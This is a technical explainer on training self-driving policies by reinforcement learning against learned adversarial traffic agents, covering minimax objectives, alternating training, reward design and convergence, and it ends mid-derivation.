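# Training self-driving policies together with learned adversarial traffic

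## The driving task, the adversary and the game between them

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a self-driving car observes into steering and acceleration. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. Many research groups train driving policies by reinforcement learning. The policy drives in a simulator, where it receives rewards for progress and penalties for crashes, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase its total reward. The other cars in the simulator usually follow a recording of real traffic or a short hand-written rule. In co-training, a second learned model, the adversary, controls one or more of the other road users and is rewarded when the driving policy does badly. Both models keep learning and adapt to each other.

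Researchers hope that training a driving policy against an opponent built to find its mistakes will lead it to make fewer of them on real roads. But the two models may keep adapting to each other without converging, or the adversary may learn only to force crashes that no driver could avoid. Training against hostile traffic may also make the policy drive worse in ordinary traffic.

### Why recorded traffic teaches little about danger

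Serious accidents are very rare per mile. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). A fleet that drove as well as the average American would record about one death every 90 million miles.

Milder trouble is more common, but still rare. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for rare and difficult situations, such as debris on the road, sudden cut-ins and odd behaviour at intersections. Their automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 percent of that, leaving 0.03 percent of the driving.

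Collecting more miles helps less than one might expect, for a reason that Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, set out mathematically. Deep learning improves a network by averaging, over a batch of examples, the direction in which each example would shift the network's parameters (the gradient). Suppose that ordinary scenes push the parameters this way and that and cancel out on average, so that only dangerous scenes carry any lesson about safety. One could then average over all scenes, or set the contribution of the ordinary ones to zero. Both estimates have the same mean. Their noise is very different:

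$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all scenes}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho_B}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{dangerous scenes only})$$

Here $\rho_B$ is the share of dangerous scenes. If it is one in a million, the ordinary scenes multiply the variance by at least a million. The proof assumes that the squared gradient is independent of whether the scene is dangerous, which Liu and Feng think is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are close to random. The factor of a million is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement. The later version of the argument, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), adds that a safer policy encounters fewer dangerous events, so each improvement makes the next one harder to learn.

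Liu and Feng point out that the set of dangerous cases has to include near misses as well as crashes, so that the learner can compare what worked with what failed.

An adversary is a way to raise $\rho_B$ deliberately. A model can learn to cut in at a bad moment, so training doesn't have to wait for a driver to do it. One argument for continuing to train the adversary is that once the policy has mastered a fixed collection of hard scenes, its remaining failures lie outside that collection. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a co-training method named ADV-0, makes this its main criticism of earlier work that generated the hard scenes once and then trained on them.

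### Driving as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the driving task to be stated as a Markov decision process, which divides time into steps, often a tenth of a second each. The state $s_t$ at step $t$ consists of the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and the road users around it, together with the layout of the road. The driving policy $\pi_\theta$, a network with parameters $\theta$, chooses an action $a_t$, usually a steering command and an acceleration. The simulator then draws the next state from a transition probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and returns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

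The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode, and training looks for the parameters that make its expected value as high as possible:

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps per second, a crash five seconds away counts about 0.61 times as much as a crash now.

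In practice the policy receives only part of the state. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy's input in the PufferDrive simulator as 1,151 numbers: seven for the ego vehicle, eight for each of the 31 nearest road users and seven for each of 128 pieces of road.

Designers choose different rewards for the driving policy. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) uses a weighted sum of five terms, which rewards speed and progress towards the goal and penalises collision damage, driving on the sidewalk and driving in the opposite lane. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) by default gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The adversary's objective depends on this choice. If the reward includes speed, the adversary can gain simply by blocking the road.

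### Simulated roads and their ordinary traffic

Most experiments in this field start from recorded scenes, usually from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that it contains about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second, for a total of 574 hours from six US cities. Waymo's researchers picked the segments for their interactions, such as merges, lane changes and turns across oncoming traffic. Xu and colleagues nevertheless class WOMD among the datasets that show mostly normal driving. Both descriptions can be true, because vehicles can interact closely during a merge without anything going wrong.

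A simulator that loads such a scene can let the other road users repeat their recorded movements, which is called log replay. The movements are real, but they do not respond to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind can drive into it.

The common alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets the acceleration of a car from its speed $v$, its gap $s$ to the car in front and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

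$$\text{acceleration}=\underbrace{a\,\bigl(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}\bigr)}_{\text{open road}}\;-\;\underbrace{a\,(s^*/s)^{2}}_{\text{braking}},\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The car speeds up towards its desired speed $v_0$ and brakes when the gap falls below the desired gap $s^*$, which combines a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ and a term that grows when the car is closing quickly on the one ahead. Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable braking rate, and Treiber and colleagues set the exponent $\delta$ to 4. The braking term makes the model collision-free by design within its single lane. IDM traffic therefore reacts, but it keeps to its lane and gives way to whatever is in front. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that a policy trained in such traffic can learn to exploit how the rule behaves instead of learning to drive among people.

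Several simulators recur in the experiments. CARLA renders two small towns in detail, with cameras, pedestrians and changing weather. This realism takes a lot of computation, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning after 10 million steps, equivalent to about 12 days of driving. MetaDrive (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives up photographic realism. It assembles road maps from standard blocks or imports real ones, fills them with replayed or IDM traffic, and runs at up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC. GPUDrive uses no images and represents road users as boxes. It loads WOMD scenes and computes more than a million steps per second on a graphics processor.

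That last figure covers simulation alone. Training is slower because the network also has to act and learn. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared whole training runs on the same graphics card, measuring how long it took to train policies that reached their goals in 80 percent of attempts. Nocturne, an older simulator, needed about 48 hours, GPUDrive about 1.7 hours and PufferDrive about four minutes. At PufferDrive's rate of roughly 300,000 training steps per second, the 10 million steps of the CARLA experiment would take about half a minute. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a simulator that reaches 1.3 million agent-steps per second on a single server-grade graphics processor. Speed matters a great deal for co-training because every change in the adversary makes some of the driving policy's old experience out of date, and every change in the driving policy does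 the same to the adversary's.

### Adding the adversary

Suppose now that a second learned model, with parameters $\psi$, decides how some of the other road users behave. The next state then depends on both models, and so does the expected return, $J(\pi_\theta,\psi)$. The usual training goal is the minimax objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\pi_\theta,\psi)$$

The inner minimisation finds the adversary that makes a given driving policy's return as low as possible, and the outer maximisation chooses the policy for which this lowest return is highest. The set $\Psi$ contains the behaviours open to the adversary, and much of the later argument is about which behaviours it should include.

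The idea came to driving from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated walking and swimming robots while a learned adversary pushed on their bodies. They updated the two models in turns. They compared the crudest version of this contest to a learner and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred to give the adversary powers that the robot lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction of the ground. They also saw that such an adversary could be unreasonably strong, always stopping the robot from doing its task and leaving it nothing to learn from.

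Adversaries differ in what they control. One kind steers and accelerates another vehicle step by step, so it can respond to every evasive move by the ego vehicle. In ADV-0, the adversary instead chooses the other car's whole future trajectory. A model trained on real traffic proposes candidate paths, and the adversary favours those that would hurt the current policy most. The path is fixed once the episode begins, so the adversary cannot respond if the policy dodges it. An adversary can also choose scenario settings, such as the number of vehicles, their starting positions or how slippery the road is, and leave the driving to IDM or a recording.

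All of these change what happens on the road, while another line of research corrupts what the policy sees. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the learned adversary perturbs the policy's observations. In a car, that would mean a neighbouring vehicle appears half a metre from its true position while its actual motion is unchanged. This training addresses faulty perception but does not teach a policy what to do when a correctly perceived truck pulls out in front of it.

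The adversary needs a limit, whatever it controls. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, call a scenario solvable if at least one driving policy can get through it safely. The minimax objective doesn't require scenarios to be solvable, so without a limit it gives the adversary full credit for a crash that no driving policy could have prevented.

### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and a small example

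In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Co-training has this form when the adversary's reward is the driving policy's reward with the sign reversed. Pinto and colleagues defined it this way, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still does. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel, so both players can lose. Real traffic is general-sum because neither driver wants to crash. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe driving as a mixed-motive problem and add that, once humans are involved, it is unclear which equilibrium a learning algorithm should aim for. The zero-sum adversary is therefore a deliberately unrealistic road user, willing to wreck its own car to disrupt someone else's trip.

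The ADV-0 paper observes that designers often reward the adversary only for collisions, while the driving policy's reward also covers progress and comfort. Such methods can look zero-sum, but the two rewards do not sum to zero, so the guarantees below do not apply.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In zero-sum games, the Nash equilibrium and the minimax solution coincide, and the minimum and maximum can be taken in either order, a result that Pinto and colleagues take from earlier work.

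$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\psi}J=\min_{\psi}\max_{\pi}J$$

This common number is the value of the game. A driving policy's exploitability is how far its return falls below that value against an adversary that has learned the best response to it.

A game with one move per player shows how this works. Call it the merge game. The driver passes either ahead of another car or behind it. At the same moment the other car either holds its speed or brakes. The driver receives:

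| | Other car holds | Other car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes ahead | −1 | +1 |
| Driver goes behind | +1 | −1 |

An adversary in the other car receives the opposite. One can picture ahead/hold as two cars arriving at the same spot, and behind/brake as two cars slowing for each other until the driver runs out of ramp. (Game theorists know this payoff table as matching pennies.)

Let the driver go ahead with probability $p$ and the other car hold with probability $q$. Going ahead earns $1-2q$ on average and going behind earns $2q-1$, so the driver's expected payoff is

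$$V(p,q)=(1-2p)(2q-1)$$

If $p$ is below one half, the first bracket is positive, and the adversary does best by always braking. If $p$ is above one half, it does best by always holding. Either way the driver gets $-|1-2p|$, which is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0. The same reasoning for the adversary gives $q=\tfrac12$. So at equilibrium both players choose each action with probability one half, and the value of the game is 0.

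Without randomness, the order of max and min matters. If the driver has to commit to one manoeuvre and the adversary knows which, the driver always gets −1, but it always gets +1 if the adversary has to commit first. Only mixed strategies make the two values equal.

In the merge game, ordinary drivers hold their speed nine times in ten rather than half the time, so $q=0.9$. Against them, a driver who always goes behind gets an average payoff of 0.8 per merge, while the equilibrium driver gets 0. But an adversary that learns to brake can lower the first driver's payoff to −1, which gives that driver an exploitability of 1, compared with 0 for the equilibrium driver. The game exaggerates the trade-off between doing well among ordinary drivers and being protected against a hostile one, because neither manoeuvre is good against both kinds of behaviour. Real roads often allow a better option,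 such as slowing early and leaving room, which may protect against a hostile driver while working almost as well among ordinary ones.

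## Training the driver and the adversary in turns

Optimizing the minimax objective exactly would require training a new worst-case adversary after every small change to the driving policy. Pinto and colleagues avoided this by training the two models in turns, a method they called robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). Many later co-training methods are variants of RARL.

### The alternating loop

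The loop begins with two networks whose parameters are random. It freezes the adversary, collects episodes in which both models act, and uses them to improve the driving policy. After a set number of updates it freezes the driving policy and improves the adversary in the same way. Then the roles swap again:

```
start with random driving policy θ and random adversary ψ
repeat N_rounds times:
    repeat N_driver times:              # adversary frozen
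        run a batch of episodes with θ and ψ
        improve θ using the driver's rewards r
    repeat N_adversary times:           # driver frozen
        run a batch of episodes with θ and ψ
        improve ψ using the adversary's rewards −r
return θ and ψ
```

Freezing one policy while training the other keeps the learning problem simple. A frozen adversary is part of the driver's environment, so the transition probabilities stay the same from one update to the next. The driver's learning problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can handle. The same holds for the adversary when the driver is frozen.

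Pinto and colleagues considered two alternatives to training in turns. Solving for the equilibrium directly requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. Training against a fixed adversary could make the policy overfit to that adversary's behavior. They describe the training loop as running until convergence, but in practice they set the number of iterations in advance, at 100 for the easiest task and 500 for the others.

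Their tasks included the swimming and walking robots, a runner, a hopper and a pole balanced on a cart. For each task, they trained 50 policies with an adversary, each from a different random starting point, and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without one.

When no adversary pushed the robots, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average score on all four. The best of 50 adversarially trained policies beat the best ordinarily trained one on the runner (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), but scored slightly lower on the swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614). On the pole, both scored 1,000. Part of the gain in the averages therefore seems to come from fewer bad training runs rather than from better top performance. Ordinary training is unreliable on such tasks, and only a small fraction of runs on the walker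 produce a stable gait.

The policies also held up better when Pinto and colleagues froze them and trained a new adversary against them, and when they changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. The friction result is more encouraging for driving because the training helped with a slippery floor even though the adversary had only pushed on the robot's body. Co-training for cars relies on a similar transfer, from a hostile driver's attacks to ordinary drivers' mistakes.

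### A disturbed car on an empty road

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies the loop to a simulated car on a three-lane road with no other traffic. The car starts in the middle lane at 10 metres per second and has ten seconds to move into, or stay in, a randomly assigned lane. The adversary adds errors to the car's steering and acceleration of up to 20 percent of their maximum (4 degrees and 0.6 m/s²). Leaving the road counts as a collision.

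With a zero-sum reward, the adversary nearly always did best by using the largest disturbance available. Ma and colleagues saw some driving policies become too cautious as a result, while others failed early and never recovered. The constant disturbance was also predictable, so a policy could learn to counter it and still cope badly with other disturbances.

Their remedy was a semi-competitive reward, which adds a cooperative term to the adversary's payoff:

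$$r_{\text{adv}}=-r+r_c$$

The term $r_c$ gives the adversary 3 points per time step for each of the two controls whose disturbance stays below the limit. The adversary draws its disturbances from a bell curve, so it earns this bonus reliably only if most of the curve lies inside the limit. Early in training, weak and strong disturbances upset the car about equally, so the adversary earns more reward with weak ones. As the driving policy improves, the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to upset the car.

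The bonus is large enough that, with many steps left, the adversary gets more reward by keeping the episode going than by causing a failure. The driving policy can get at most about 3.5 points per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses still gains at least 2.5 points per step while the car stays on the road. Forcing the car off the road gives it at most 11 points, once, and ends the episode. This side effect of the bonus may be part of the reason the training was gentler.

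Ma and colleagues compared five policies over 500 runs per test. One was trained without an adversary, two by plain alternation and two by fictitious self-play, with each method used once with each kind of reward. In fictitious self-play, each model trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. Only the policy trained with fictitious self-play and the semi-competitive reward did well in every test. It had no failures under heavy random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. When the test car's steering responded more slowly than in training, or its axles were in a different place, this policy was safer than the one trained without an adversary and earned only slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarially trained policies were worse than that baseline in both safety and efficiency.

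Plain alternation did poorly, but the comparison was not quite even, because Ma and colleagues matched the methods by training time rather than by number of samples. All the methods included the same initial 5,000 iterations of ordinary training. After that, the baseline learned from about 40 million samples, while the driver in the alternating loop learned from about 8 million, because its batches were smaller and half of the updates went to the adversary.

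### Adversaries in other vehicles

*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) trains adversaries that drive other cars. This is only half of the loop, since the driver they face is hand-written and never learns. But the paper also addresses how to decide which adversary deserves credit for a failure and how adversaries can learn when failures are rare, two problems that researchers will face in any loop with several adversaries.

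The driving test takes place on a two-lane, one-way coastal road in AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft. The hand-written driver follows a path that a human demonstrated and moves away from any car that comes too close. One or two adversaries try to make it crash or arrive very late. Each also has a personal reward for staying near the path and driving fast, which it stands to lose if it drives unnaturally:

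$$r_i=\text{personal reward}_i+\alpha\cdot\text{adversarial reward}_i$$

After a failure, Wachi reruns the episode with each adversary alone, and then with pairs, to find which were needed to cause it. The method then divides the adversarial reward among the time steps, giving more to those in which the adversary was close to the driver. It also stores successful and failed episodes separately and draws a fixed share of each training batch from each store, so that every batch includes some of the rare failures.

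The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which each party failed.

| How the adversaries were trained | One adversary: driver fails | Adversary fails | Two adversaries: driver fails | Adversaries fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 and 98.2 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
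| …with reward spread over time steps | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
| …and responsible adversaries identified | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1 and 3.3 |
| …and separate stores (full method) | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2 and 3.4 |

Adversaries with no personal reward ram the driver. Adding the personal reward stops this but leaves them almost harmless until the method identifies which of their actions led to the failure. With the full method, they cause most episodes to fail and rarely crash themselves. In one example, an adversary makes the driver hit a rock without itself touching anything.

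It is puzzling that identifying the responsible adversary raises the failure rate from 42.3 to 65.6 percent even when there is only one adversary to blame. Some of the differences between rows may therefore be chance variation between training runs. The adversaries' low crash rate indicates only that they rarely wrecked their own cars, and the driver may still have had no way to avoid failing.

### One pass instead of many

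A simpler design trains each model once and then retrains the driver. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) did this on a simulated four-lane highway. They first trained a driving policy among IDM vehicles, then froze it and trained an adversary against it. Finally, they trained a driving policy among vehicles controlled by the finished adversary.

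Their adversary receives 1 point if only the ego vehicle collides, 0.5 if both vehicles do, −1 if only the adversary does, and 0 otherwise. The adversary scores highest when it makes the ego vehicle crash and avoids colliding itself, but if its chance of doing so is below 50%, it does better by driving into the ego vehicle.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the retrained policy in 100 runs on a three-lane highway with adversarial traffic, where it earned more reward and lasted longer than the original policy. *PCASim* (2026) reports a similar gain from training only the ego vehicle. After learning to avoid adversarial vehicles with fixed behaviour, the ego vehicle had roughly 30 percent fewer collisions on average, without timing out more often.

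Neither result shows what would happen if the adversary could learn again. The danger is that a new adversary could beat the retrained driver, as the merge game illustrates. A driver trained in ordinary traffic goes behind, and an adversary learns to beat it by braking. After retraining against that adversary, the driver always goes ahead and scores a perfect +1 against it. But the driver's average payoff among ordinary drivers drops from 0.8 to −0.8, and a new adversary that holds its speed would reduce it to −1. The driver's exploitability is still 1.

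Driving offers safer manoeuvres than this game does, so the reversal may be less complete, but a test against the training adversary still cannot detect it. True alternation at least gives the adversary a chance to respond. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) does this by generating hard scenarios during training against the latest version of the policy. But if each player in the merge game trained to completion before every swap, the two would cycle through the same four combinations forever.

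### Why many designs drop the zero-sum reward

Ma, Wachi and Srinivasan all give their adversaries a reward other than the negative of the driver's reward. Srinivasan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that vehicles in traffic are not fully competitive. The contents of the driver's reward provide a practical reason as well.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a zero-sum adversary may learn to make the ride slow or uncomfortable instead of dangerous. This could happen with their own driving reward, which at each step gives the policy its speed as a fraction of the maximum and subtracts 1 point for a collision. Halving the car's speed from the maximum for two steps therefore reduces the driver's reward by as much as the collision penalty, although a crash that ends the episode also loses the driver any later rewards. They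 reward their adversary only for collisions.

Fan and colleagues' adversary alters the driving policy's observations rather than the traffic. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the resulting policy, IGCARL, succeeded in 87.2 percent of episodes under the largest perturbation, compared with 68.2 percent for the best rival. This comparison does not show whether rewarding the adversary only for collisions is better, because Fan and colleagues describe the rival's adversary as aiming at collisions too.

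To stop the adversary from profiting from unavoidable crashes, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give it an objective with two parts:

$$\max_{\psi}\;\; -\alpha\,J(\pi_\theta,\psi)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi)$$

Here $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return any policy could get against this adversary. Suppose a crash gives a return of −1 and safe passage +1. With $\alpha=1$, the zero-sum case, the adversary scores 1 for any crash. With $\alpha=0.5$, it still scores 1 for a crash that a better driver would have avoided, but 0 for an unavoidable crash. Huang and colleagues estimate $V^*$ by training a third policy alongside the other two, so the estimate is only as good as that policy. They report more stable training and more robust policies on robot control and highway merging.

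Hand-set rewards remain common because they take little effort. *WorldOcc* (2026), a simulator for testing driving systems, uses a collision reward of +20 and a penalty of 10 points for its adversarial vehicles. These vehicles threaten the ego vehicle more than scripted aggressive vehicles do, but they leave the road and conflict with other traffic about as often as the scripted ones.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* defends the zero-sum reward. It argues that an adversary that looks only for collisions misses other failures, such as running off the road, and that a driver trained against it can overfit to a few kinds of crash. ADV-0 therefore scores the adversary on the driver's whole return. This objection is compatible with that of Fan and colleagues. A zero-sum adversary attacks whatever the driver's reward measures, so it is useful to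 the extent that the reward penalizes danger heavily enough.

Giving up the zero-sum guarantees matters less when the policies are neural networks. Huang and colleagues point out that the return is not a well-behaved function of a network's parameters, so the minimax and maximin values generally differ even in a zero-sum game.

### Update ratio, frozen players and stored data

Building such a loop requires deciding how much to train each side before switching to the other. Ma and colleagues gave both models five updates per round for 4,000 rounds. The one-pass pipeline, at the other extreme, trains each side fully and gives the adversary no second turn. Short turns keep either model from overfitting to one version of its opponent, but the driver may never face an adversary that has fully exploited its current weakness.

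Freezing is also a choice. Huang and colleagues update the driver and the adversary in every iteration, and adjust the driver's gradient for the adversary's likely reaction:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}$$

The first term is the ordinary one, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second measures how a change in the driver would shift the adversary's best response, $\psi^*$, and how much that shift would reduce the driver's performance. Computing it requires second derivatives, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is slow for large networks unless approximated.

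The remaining decision is which data to keep. Pinto and colleagues used an algorithm that learns from new episodes at every update. Its data always match the current opponent, but it needs a lot of simulation. Algorithms that reuse old experience need less simulation. Wachi could safely keep up to a million entries in each replay buffer because the hand-written driver never changed. When the driver and the adversary both train, old entries record what happened against an earlier version of the opponent. ADV-0 limits this problem by keeping only the driver's most recent trajectories in each scene, which it uses to estimate how much harm a new attack would do. Fictitious self-play deliberately stores old behaviour because it needs the average of past behaviour.

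Training also has to include ordinary driving. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called CARRL, again with an adversary that alters observations rather than traffic. The adversary could act in at most 5 of the 30 steps in an episode, and half of each training batch came from undisturbed driving. A variant whose adversary attacked at every step did worse even without attacks, and Wei and colleagues attributed this to a lack of undisturbed examples. In undisturbed traffic, CARRL and a policy trained without an adversary both completed every left turn, but CARRL drove about 15 percent more slowly.

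## Whether alternating training converges, cycles or forgets

While one model is frozen, the other has an ordinary learning problem. Once the adversary is updated, the same steering command in the same traffic can lead to a different outcome, so the driving policy that was best in the last turn may no longer be. Updates to the driving policy change the adversary's learning problem in the same way, and researchers call such problems non-stationary. The usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume a fixed environment, so they apply within a single turn but not across many turns.

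### Small steps in the merge game

In the merge game, if each player trains to completion before the other takes its turn, their policies cycle forever. Neural networks learn in small steps instead, which might allow the policies to converge.

Let $p$ now be the probability that the driver goes behind, and $q$, as before, the probability that the other car holds its speed. Write $x=2p-1$ and $y=2q-1$. Both run from −1 to 1, and the driver's expected payoff is $xy$. The equilibrium, where each player chooses either action with probability 1/2, is at $x=y=0$.

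The driver raises its payoff by moving $x$ in the direction of $y$. The adversary lowers it by moving $y$ in the direction of $-x$. If both take a gradient step of size $s$ at the same moment, then

$$x'=x+s\,y,\qquad y'=y-s\,x$$

and, since the cross terms cancel,

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+s^2)\,(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. With $s=0.1$, the distance doubles in about 140 steps, while the players circle the equilibrium about twice. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral ends in a permanent cycle in which the driver swings between always going behind and always going ahead.

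Taking turns is slightly better. If the adversary responds to the driver's new $x'$ instead of the old $x$, the quantity $x^2+y^2+s\,xy$ stays exactly constant across rounds, so the players orbit the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. This version is closest to RARL with one update per turn.

The players' average behaviour does approach the equilibrium. Each driver update adds $s\,y$ to $x$, and $x$ stays bounded, so over many rounds $y$ must average close to zero. The same argument applies to $x$. If a driver were picked at random from all past versions before each merge, it would go behind about half the time, while the latest version could be anywhere on the orbit. Methods that keep old opponents rely on this reasoning.

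Now suppose the adversary pays a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Ordinary drivers in this game hold their speed nine times in ten, which corresponds to $y=0.8$, so let the adversary minimise

$$xy+\frac{k}{2}\,(y-0.8)^2$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. The driver's update stays the same and the adversary's becomes

$$y'=y-s\,\bigl(x+k\,(y-0.8)\bigr)$$

The new term works like friction. For $k$ below 2, simultaneous steps now converge whenever $s$ is smaller than $k$. With $k=0.5$ and $s=0.1$, the distance to the resting point shrinks by about 2 percent per step on average. The driver stops moving only when $y=0$, and the adversary then stops only when $x=0.8k$. This holds for $k$ up to 1.25, because $x$ cannot exceed 1.

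The penalty was supposed to make the adversary behave more like a human, but when training settles, the adversary still brakes half the time and the driver's behavior has changed instead. With $k=0.5$, the driver goes behind 70 percent of the time and averages 0.32 among ordinary drivers, up from 0, but an adversary free of the penalty can now push it down to −0.4. Above $k=1.25$, the adversary does start to behave more like a human, with $y=0.8-1/k$, but the driver then always goes behind and its exploitability is 1. The penalty therefore makes training converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original one.

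### What the linear case shows

The most complete convergence results concern systems much simpler than traffic. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the linear-quadratic case, in which a controller tries to keep a deviation $z$ near zero while an adversary disturbs it:

$$z_{t+1}=A z_t+B u_t+C w_t,\qquad \text{cost}_t=Q z_t^2+R_u u_t^2-R_w w_t^2$$

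In this version, the state is a single number. A car's small deviations from the centre of its lane behave roughly like this. The controller chooses $u=-Kz$ to make the total cost small, and the adversary chooses $w=-Lz$ to make it large. The last term penalises the adversary for the force it uses.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the deviation would grow by a factor of 2.7 per step if nobody intervened. With both players acting, the factor is $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$, and the system is stable only if this lies between −1 and 1. With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so deviations die out. If the controller is then frozen while the adversary trains, $L$ increases until, at about 2.47, the factor reaches 1. Beyond that point deviations grow without limit, the cost is no longer defined and training cannot continue. The step size was only $10^{-10}$, so overly large steps did not cause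 this failure.

A better starting controller doesn't always help. With $K=-6.6$ the adversary has a finite best response, $L=-2.56$, and the system stays stable. But training the controller for long enough against a frozen copy of this adversary moved the controller into the unstable region. The frozen adversary's force is proportional to the deviation, so it incurs a penalty of about 13.6 per unit of squared deviation, while the controller's own penalty for that deviation is only 1. The controller can therefore improve its score by letting the deviation grow, which raises the adversary's penalty, without getting any better at control.

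Zhang and colleagues proved convergence for a different schedule, which they call a double loop. The adversary trains to its best response before each small update of the controller. If the first controller can already withstand the worst-case disturbance, and the steps are small enough, the controller converges to the equilibrium at a rate proportional to $1/N$ after $N$ updates. Every controller along the way also withstands the worst case. The proof relies on the fact that any point where both gradients vanish in a linear-quadratic game is a Nash equilibrium, which shouldn't be expected for neural networks in traffic.

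They also simulated schedules that need less computation. From a robust start, training worked well with one adversary update per controller update and with simultaneous updates, but failed with some schedules that used several adversary updates. They have no proof for any of these variants. A controller that starts out too fragile can first be repaired by reducing the largest factor by which it amplifies disturbances until that factor is below 1. After this repair, the controller that began at $K=-4.6$ also converged. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* also analyses the linear-quadratic case, for a class of algorithms that learn a value estimate alongside the policy.

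For driving, the warm-up without an adversary that Ma and colleagues used is sensible, but it may not produce a good starting point for adversarial training, since the controller at $K=-4.6$ also did fine until an adversary was introduced. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* argues that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that an adversary that gets too strong too early can bias the training data and even leave the policy less robust.

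The training schedule also matters. In the proof, the adversary is fully trained before every driver update, but ADV-0 updates its adversary only once every five driver updates.

### Letting the driver lead

The double loop treats the driver as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the other player responds. Huang and colleagues argue that this order matches deployment, since designers fix the policy before the world reacts to it.

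The cycling in the merge game stops if the driver acts as leader and anticipates the adversary's best response. The driver's payoff is then $-|x|$, which falls as $x$ moves away from 0 in either direction. The driver therefore moves towards $x=0$ and then stays within one step of it.

With the penalty added, the leader does something new. The adversary's best response is $y=0.8-x/k$, so a driver that counts only its own payoff maximises

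$$x\,\Bigl(0.8-\frac{x}{k}\Bigr)$$

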